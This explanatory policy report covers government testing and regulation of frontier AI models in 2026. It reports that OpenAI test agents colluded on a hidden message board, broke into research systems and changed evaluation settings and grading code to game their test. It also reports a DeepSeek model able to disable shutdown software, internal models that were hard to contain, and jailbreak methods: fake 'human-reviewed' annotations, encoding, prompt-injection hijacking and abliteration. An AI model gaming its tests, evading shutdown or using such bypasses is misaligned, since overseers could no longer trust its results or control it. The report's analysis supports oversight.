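Since August the administration has disclosed more about what companies promise than about how it tests their models. At the end of September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the commitment centres on internal controls and independent audits. It is separate from the testing framework and, as the headline suggests, not legally binding.

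### CAISSI and its independence

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress set aside up to $10 million for 2024. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it had its current name.

CAISI's role grew in May 2026, when it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI then had agreements with most of the best-known American developers, and it has also tested Chinese models.

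A month later, the executive order put the NSA, an intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models needed special attention. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, got only a consulting role. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called this a significant choice. The NSA has deep expertise in hacking and can work with classified information, but it publishes far less than a standards agency does. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear what resources the benchmarking will need.

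In June, officials told CAISSI to pause public reports on its reviews while the administration carried out the order, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The article also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. The pause doesn't necessarily make the testing worse, but customers can no longer compare a developer's description of its test results with the testers' own.

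In November the Associated Press reported that White House officials had recently gained more direct influence over CAISSI. The centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The report relies on unnamed sources and is not evidence that anyone altered a finding. The arrangement could help if it got an urgent warning to the president sooner. But the White House also wants American companies to stay ahead of China and has its own disputes with some of them, so it may have reason to prefer some test results to others. A formal reporting line would at least leave a record of who made which requests.

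### UK AISI's place in the queue

Britain's institute, UK AISI, also works by agreement with developers. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Developers cooperate partly because its testers are good and partly because a favourable government result is useful to them. UK AISI has kept publishing detailed findings in 2026, so while CAISI's reports are on hold, much of the public evidence from government testing of American models comes from Britain.

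In September 2026 the US government asked to test models first. Britain still got early access after that, and UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. But the order of testing could matter. If a developer allows a month before launch and American testers use three weeks, British testers have one week left, which is too little to design new tests. Testing at the same time would avoid this and let each government check the other's results, although two teams that share methods may miss the same problems.

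### Fable 5: from launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went through more outside testing than most models. In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Anthropic also doubled the number of employees working on those safeguards by moving people from other teams. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

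Anthropic launched two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Neither product went through the new procedure, because the executive order was a week old and the framework did not exist yet.

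Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers flagged the problem to US officials.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either product, whether they were abroad or in the United States. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even when it happens inside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both products down for everyone. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports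 that a source familiar with the company told Fortune that officials had allowed 90 minutes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass.

Negotiations took two weeks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company citing "significant progress". He lifted the controls on both products on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after almost 19 days offline.

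In return, Lutnick required Anthropic to look for and address security problems, report malicious use to the government, and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests. Anthropic says some of this continued existing work, but the timing makes it hard to call the offer purely voluntary. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce".

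Anthropic also changed the product by training a new classifier to screen requests and answers, and found that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall

The government said little publicly about its reasons. Anthropic says that the directive gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The Next Web, citing anonymous sources, says the government may also have feared that a group linked to China might use the bypass to reach Mythos's abilities. No official had confirmed this when the controls were lifted.

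Anthropic's case rests mainly on a comparison with older and weaker models, which it gave the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one instance Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are correct, taking Fable 5 away did not deprive criminals of any capability shown in the report.

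This argument is strong on what Amazon demonstrated but weaker on what the same technique might have achieved on harder targets. Getting a model to do something easy shows only the minimum that a bypass allows. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared a model, so a bypass that kept working on harder tasks could have given the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for about two weeks, Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Officials could not have been sure of that on 12 June.

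There was therefore a reasonable case for a short pause while experts tried the bypass on difficult targets. The directive as written is much harder to justify. It set no test that Anthropic could pass to get its product back and, if the company's account is right, did not identify the flaw. It also sorted users by nationality, which has little to do with whether a jailbreak is dangerous. If the nationality checks had worked, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a French hospital lost access.

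Anthropic's broader objection was that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's automated attack, supports the claim that safeguards are vulnerable. Whether recalls would stop nearly all releases depends on whether officials meant to apply the same standard to everyone, and they never published a standard. Anthropic did not dispute that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

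Much of the public record comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. Its first statement described minor, previously known vulnerabilities but did not mention the exploit code, which the company acknowledged in its 30 June account. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's public reports were on hold, so Anthropic was the only public source for this claim.

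### The missing pass mark

The testers had found no universal jailbreak before launch, and Amazon reported a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. Both findings can be right. The dispute arose because nobody had decided in advance whether a narrow jailbreak counted as a failure, or what should happen if it did.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria. The last column here is a rough reading of Amazon's finding, based on Anthropic's description of it:

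| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes the user well beyond what existing tools can do | Low, since weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low on the published evidence |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little effort to turn into a real attack | Unclear, since the prompting was simple but the flaws were minor |
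| Discoverability | Other people can easily find the technique | Probably high, since it amounted to asking the model to fix flaws in some code |

A shared scale would have made the 12 June argument between Anthropic and the government more specific, but it would not have ended it, because someone must still decide which scores justify a warning, a new filter or a recall. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would apply to, so a government that adopted it would want to set those thresholds itself.

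A usable rule might require that a named team fail to find a universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours, and that no narrow jailbreak let users do more than they could with models already on sale. Anthropic could have tested Fable 5 against such a rule before launch, and officials could have checked Amazon's finding against it within days. But developers may do only the minimum that a published rule requires, and the second condition would get looser every time somebody released a more capable model with weak safeguards.

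The order's classified threshold determines which models the government wants to see. Neither the threshold nor anything else in the order's text specifies what result would make a model unfit for release.

One case can't show how often government reviewers make mistakes, and it isn't clear which kind of mistake this was. If the bypass was as harmless as Anthropic says, the directive was a false rejection that lasted 19 days. If it could have opened up Mythos's abilities, the earlier testing had come close to a false clearance, which Amazon caught. No one can know what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online in June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at around the same time. That suggests Fable 5 was not a complete exception, but two decisions by the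 same administration within weeks are a small sample.

### Flaws that developers fixed

Government testing has had less publicized successes. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 in 2025, it let American and British government testers attack several versions of the classifiers meant to catch jailbreaks. Anthropic showed the testers the classifiers' scores, which ordinary attackers don't see, so they could tell how close a failed attempt had come and adjust the next one.

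The testers found that some false annotations, such as a note claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, could get a harmful request past the classifiers completely, and Anthropic patched this. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised a harmful exchange by encoding it. Attackers could have invented another code if Anthropic had blocked only that one, so it redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole type of attack.

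This is better evidence for the value of early access than a favourable test result would be, because the testers found a specific flaw and the developer changed its product. The main weakness is that the account, from September 2025, is by Anthropic, which had reason to present the collaboration as a success. Outsiders also cannot tell how many similar flaws the testers missed. The developer in this case wanted to know about its mistakes, so the case does not show what would happen if testers found a flaw that a company preferred to ignore.

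CAISI had a similar success in 2025 with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, though this product was already on sale. Its testers found two security vulnerabilities and combined them with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads. About half the time, the combination let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. A test of the model alone would have missed this, since the attack also needed faults in the surrounding software. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

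## Developers and models that the review does not reach

CAISI also tests models whose developers never submitted them. It usually has to wait until such a model is public, when it can warn people about the model but it's too late to delay its release.

### Chinese models that CAISI tested after release

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with four American ones. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely to obey an attacker's instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

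GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. It also refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the 10 exploit-development tasks that testers gave it without a malicious explanation. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

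CAISI didn't need Z.ai's help to test the model. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on servers it rented, so Z.ai had no chance to supply a version altered to behave better in the tests. But most people use a model through a hosted service, which may add filters. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

This also makes the comparison with American models somewhat unfair. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the developers' extra filters switched on, as the public gets them, but tested the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, without added filters. That is the right comparison for a company choosing between renting an American model and downloading GLM-5.2, but it is less useful for judging Z.ai's own chatbot.

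CAISI is also in an awkward position as a judge, because Howard Lutnick, the head of its department, declared in the announcement of the DeepSeek results that "American AI dominates". The evaluation scored both how often models repeated Chinese government narratives and how easily attackers could hijack them, and a reader could easily take the narrative scores as evidence about hijacking. Coverage has also been uneven. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI published results on abilities, censorship and downloads, but none on jailbreaks or hijacking.

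The later reports, however, do not look like propaganda. CAISI chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, and reported that the model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven tests. UK AISI ran its own tests of GLM-5.2's hacking skills and reached much the same conclusion as CAISI.

Slow assessment is a bigger problem. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI published its assessment on 17 July, by which time anyone who wanted the weights could have downloaded them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a Chinese translation of its report. Three days is enough time to run existing automated tests but not to find out why a model failed them.

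Chinese developers publish few safety results that could fill the gap. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. In *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), China Economic Review reports that 31 of them had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may well have tested more privately, since China's standard has them assess their services for the authorities. The count gives minor variants as much weight as flagship models. Chinese evaluators have also begun to publish. In October 2026 a Chinese AI safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent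 tests* (AsiaOne, 2026).

### What a regulator can still control

A regulator can't easily make a company with no local office submit its model for review, but it can often put pressure on the businesses between that company and its users. It can ask Apple and Google to remove an app, or forbid government departments to buy the product. It can require the developer to appoint a local representative who has to answer letters and can be fined. The EU's AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, with an exemption for many open-source models.

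Cloud companies are a less obvious point of control, and the largest open models make them more useful. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Few people own that much hardware, so most users would have to rent it or buy access from a company that does. This control doesn't cover smaller models or anyone who rents computers in another country.

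Several governments have tried these measures on DeepSeek. In Italy, the company withdrew its app from the stores on 29 January 2025, two weeks after launching it worldwide, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*. The data protection authority had been asking what happened to users' data. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. Its website was still reachable after the app was withdrawn.

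The Italian consumer regulator later had more success. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, represented by a law firm, promised changes and a progress report within 120 days, and could face a fine of up to €10 million if it failed to make the changes. Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, pointed out that DeepSeek could easily change its interface and terms, but technical improvements were harder to guarantee.

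South Korea got results faster. On 10 February 2025, DeepSeek named a local agent there and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. Five days later it suspended downloads of its app at the regulator's suggestion, as Asia Business Daily reported at the time. The newspaper's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek restored the app on 28 April after revising its privacy policy and accepting some of the government's recommendations. The regulator found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission, according to The Sun's *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*.

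The United States used its purchasing power through a July 2026 order, made public in October, that required federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* explains that the order also covers other companies' software built on DeepSeek's models, and that agencies had 60 days to ask for exceptions. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that private use is unaffected and that agencies will struggle to track the model inside other products. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security.

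Korea's two-month suspension probably achieved the most, because DeepSeek wanted the users back and knew what it had to change. But all three governments acted mainly over data, consumer information or supply-chain security. None of them made access depend on a test of whether the model could help a hacker. The main American worry is that DeepSeek's servers are in China. That doesn't apply to a copy that an American company runs on its own computers, but the order covers that copy too. People can also get around app bans by using a virtual private network to hide which country they are in (GZERO Media, *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*).

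### Open weights and modified copies

Approval of an open-weight model covers one set of files. Anyone can download those files, change them and publish the result under a new name. That person may have no company or address and may not intend to apply for approval. Reviewers can tell from a hash that a copy has changed, but not whether the change improved its Portuguese or stopped it from refusing harmful requests.

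Removing refusals is easy. Someone can fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies, or use abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and suppresses it. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse, because they measure only what a person can get by prompting. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. AISI's testers had little need to reverse it, since DeepSeek V4 Pro refused hacking tasks only occasionally, and when it did they asked again.

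Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, although UK AISI found with protein models that further training can undo this as well. It is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because a model that knows enough to fix software flaws knows most of what it needs to exploit them.

This matters because open models appear to be only months behind closed ones. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On AISI's long simulated attacks, it matched closed models released nearly seven months earlier, though this is weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also warned that its results could not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

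Kimi K3, which came out in July, did worse than the best American models in tests of cyberattack skills. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

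In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which competes with Z.ai, warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated and cites Kimi K3's failures in the browser tests, but those results are reassuring only about Kimi K3, which is an older and different model.

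Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security analyst who expected attackers to build their own tools on GLM-5.2 instead of buying jailbreaks and stolen accounts. But another expert in the article said that most AI-written malware found so far wasn't very good and that attackers lacked the skill to use AI at scale.

Reviewers can adapt to open weights by assuming that the safeguards will be removed and judging the model on what it can do without them. They also need to report before the weights are published, which a staged release makes possible. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July, in time to affect the decision. They reported that the safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting attacks, but Moonshot still published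 the weights.

Even a good early test can underestimate what people will later build from a model's weights. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same base model, and Z.ai attributes all of its gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). A hobbyist couldn't have done that training, but another well-funded company or a government might have. A reviewer who cleared GLM-5.2 in June because it wasn't skilled enough to be dangerous would not have accounted for how much more capable further training could make it.

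### Models in use before release

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills, and no customer could use them. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

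On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The break-in is also worrying for release reviews, which rely heavily on the developer's test results. An agent that can change the settings of its own tests can corrupt those results before any reviewer sees them.

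Other unreleased models may be more dangerous. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Axios relied on insiders, and outsiders can't check how capable the models are, but neither company denied the report. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

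A review at release comes too late for several of the risks these models create. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist. Staff may give a model access to the company's code and computers months before launch. Even if the reviewers refuse to approve the release, the company can keep using the model internally, where it may do the most sensitive work, including helping to build its successor.

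A strict release review could make this worse. According to Axios, staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did so would avoid the review while still benefiting from the model. Anthropic has pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The natural remedy is to start the review earlier. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that developers notify the government before a very large training run and eventually submit a risk assessment for approval, as operators do before a rocket launch. Independent tests would continue during training, and approval for release would be the last stage. The assessment before training would have to rely on forecasts, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. A second checkpoint, before staff give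 the model wide access to internal systems, could use real test results. Government guidance has started to cover the period before release. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

### Developers below the threshold

Someone must decide which models are important enough to review, and lawmakers have often used the amount of computing that went into training. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would therefore need

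6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have extra duties to test them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. An American executive order from 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The example model would be just over the European threshold and far below the old American one.

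These thresholds are attractive because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts, whereas it learns a model's abilities only afterwards. They also spare small companies. Belfield acknowledged that his scheme would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly, because developers could then reach the same abilities with less computing. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that this was already becoming a problem because companies were getting gains from both initial training and "reasoning", in which a model does more computing while it answers.

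On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Under the old American threshold of 10²⁶, the government would have missed some of the most capable models in the world. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ may still have covered them, but Kaplan didn't say whether they exceeded it.

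Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent gains, though he still thought computing power was perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated that efficiency improved about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about 15 months. A fixed threshold would soon miss models as capable as those it was written to cover, although it would still cover the newest models from companies that kept spending more.

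Kaplan says public estimates of Anthropic's training computing have typically been too high, which makes outside estimates a poor way to catch a developer that reports too little. A dishonest company could count only its final training run, or leave out the computing used to train another model whose answers it trained on. Training on a stronger model's answers, called distillation, transfers abilities without most of the original computing. The US government accuses DeepSeek and other Chinese start-ups of distilling American models on a large scale, which Beijing denies.

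Belfield describes one possible way to detect hidden training runs. An auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company's secrets stay safe. But the audits still require consent, which a foreign government may refuse to give.

A threshold based on abilities, like the NSA's classified one for hacking, is closer to what a reviewer cares about, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it crosses the threshold. A sensible compromise would be to run a short set of standard tests on every model above a low computing threshold, then fully review any model that scored well on the tests of dangerous abilities. Open models that others have modified would still need separate treatment, because abliteration, which removes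 a model's trained refusals, uses too little computing to reach any computing threshold.

### Accepting another country's tests

Countries could reduce the gaps, and spare developers repeated tests, by recognising each other's results. About 30 countries already do this for the Common Criteria security certificates described earlier. Since 2014, however, they have generally accepted certificates only up to level 2 of 7, unless they have agreed on shared requirements for that type of product. Governments apparently trust each other's laboratories less with difficult checks than with simple ones.

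For AI, the easiest approach would be for countries to recognise each other's measurements but make their own decisions. Britain could accept an American finding that a model completed 17 steps of a simulated attack and still set a different limit. Even measurements can be hard to compare. In reports released six days apart, CAISI published scores of 21.4% and 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, the browser-flaw test. *GLM-5.3*, the model's own page, explains that Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on the same test in a different agent program and gave it credit for anything it achieved in any of three "revisions". All these scores may be honest, but a country that recognised another's results would need the exact version, software and scoring rules behind them.

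Developers can also mislead by choosing which tests to report. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, but CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test, where V4 Pro got 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 91%. On a private software test that DeepSeek could not have prepared for, V4 Pro got 44% and Opus 4.6 got 60%. A foreign reviewer who only repeated DeepSeek's own tests would have confirmed its scores without finding this larger gap.

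How much a reviewer can check from abroad depends on the claim:

| Developer's claim | What a foreign reviewer needs | Possible without the developer's help? |
|---|---|---|
| An open model achieved a certain score | The weights and exact test settings | Yes, if the settings are public |
| The company's own chatbot refuses dangerous requests | Ordinary accounts and repeated tests | Partly, because the company can change the service at any time |
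| Training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations | Data-centre records and training logs | No |
| The weights are safe from theft | An inspection of the company's security | No |
| Staff did not use the model before testing it | Internal logs and interviews | No |

The last three rows require inspectors inside the country. Allies might agree to that, but agreement among rivals would be much harder to reach, and the existing network of government AI institutes does not include China. Belfield proposed an international agency that would certify each country's system of regulation, with access to advanced chips as the reward. American export controls already keep many of those chips from China, so threatening to withhold them would have little effect there. Offering to restore access might have more effect, but the United States would then give up its main advantage in exchange for inspections it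 might not trust.

Smaller steps look more likely. ABC News reported in October that the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China had also just proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models. If those restrictions covered published weights, they might do more to keep powerful Chinese models off foreign computers than any foreign review could.

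### Whether partial coverage is worth having

A review that covers only some developers can still reduce accidents. Seat-belt laws were worth having even though old cars had no belts. The main danger is that the review makes approved products so slow or expensive that people switch to unapproved ones.

Suppose 80 of 100 people use products subject to review and 20 use products that are not. Without the review, each person in the first group causes one accident and each in the second causes three, for a total of 80 + 60 = 140. A review that halves accidents in the first group lowers the total to 40 + 60 = 100. But each person who switches to an unreviewed product adds 2.5 accidents, so if more than 16 of the 80 switch, there are more accidents than without the review. If unreviewed products caused only one accident per person, switching could at most cancel the review's benefit, and only if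 all 80 switched. Whether reviewing only some products reduces accidents therefore depends on how risky the unreviewed ones are and how easily customers switch to them, and nobody has measured either well for AI.

Deliberate misuse is different because an attacker can look for the product with the weakest safeguards, so strong protections on 80% of products may stop far less than 80% of attacks. They still help if the protected models can do things that the unprotected ones can't. That was true of hacking in July 2026, when the best American models took control of the browser's engine in about half of the tests and Kimi K3 never did. Safeguards on the American models were denying criminals an ability they could not get by downloading an open model. Once an open model catches up, those safeguards protect much less. Until then, defenders benefit most if they get early access to the stronger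 models and use them to find and fix flaws.

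## Who may refuse a release, and whether approval should be mandatory

No American law required developers of the strongest models to prove before release that their safeguards worked. Only a few laws worldwide let an official block an AI system's release, and most of them depend on what the system is for rather than how capable it is.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is AI built into products, such as lifts and many medical devices, that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws. The notified body that examines the product also checks the AI requirements, and the maker can't sell the product without that body's certificate.

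The second group is a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control. Most providers of these systems assess themselves. They check their quality controls and technical documents against the Act, sign a declaration, and put the CE mark on the system. The main exception is providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, who may assess themselves only if they have fully followed official European standards or specifications. Otherwise, they must use a notified body. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

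A company can therefore sell a program that rejects thousands of job applicants after assessing it itself, while software that looks for tumours usually needs an outside assessment. National authorities can later order a self-assessed product off the market, and they can use a false declaration as evidence against its maker.

These checks were due to start in August 2026, but the standards were late, and amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them:

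| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models already on sale in August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems on the list of uses | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

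The EU AI Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release. They have to write technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model passes the Act's threshold for systemic risk, its developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

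Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to models already on the market, and the Act does not make developers wait for the Commission before launching.

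### China's filing duty

China comes closest to licensing chatbots. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The company assesses its own service against the national standard, using the pass marks described in an earlier section, and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. That office can test the service before passing the application to the national office.

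Companies generally wait until the regulator accepts their filing before they open a service to the public, so filing works more like approval than notification. The regulator had listed 302 services by the end of 2024. An app that uses a model already on the list needs only a simpler local registration.

The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company can run a powerful model internally without filing. The filing duty also applies to services, which makes it a poor fit for model weights published for anyone to download.

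### What American states require

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have gone beyond disclosure by creating a Board of Frontier Models and prohibiting the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California instead adopted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

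New York similarly weakened its RAISE Act. As the legislature passed it in 2025, the act would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that clause. From 1 January 2027, the amended law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

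Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires large developers to get an independent audit every year. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described this as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor can report that a company broke its own safety framework, but can't stop a launch.

These laws penalize developers for failing to make required disclosures or keep their own commitments. A developer that published a weak framework, followed it and reported incidents on time could release a dangerous model without violating any of these duties, though its victims might still sue.

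### The bills before Congress

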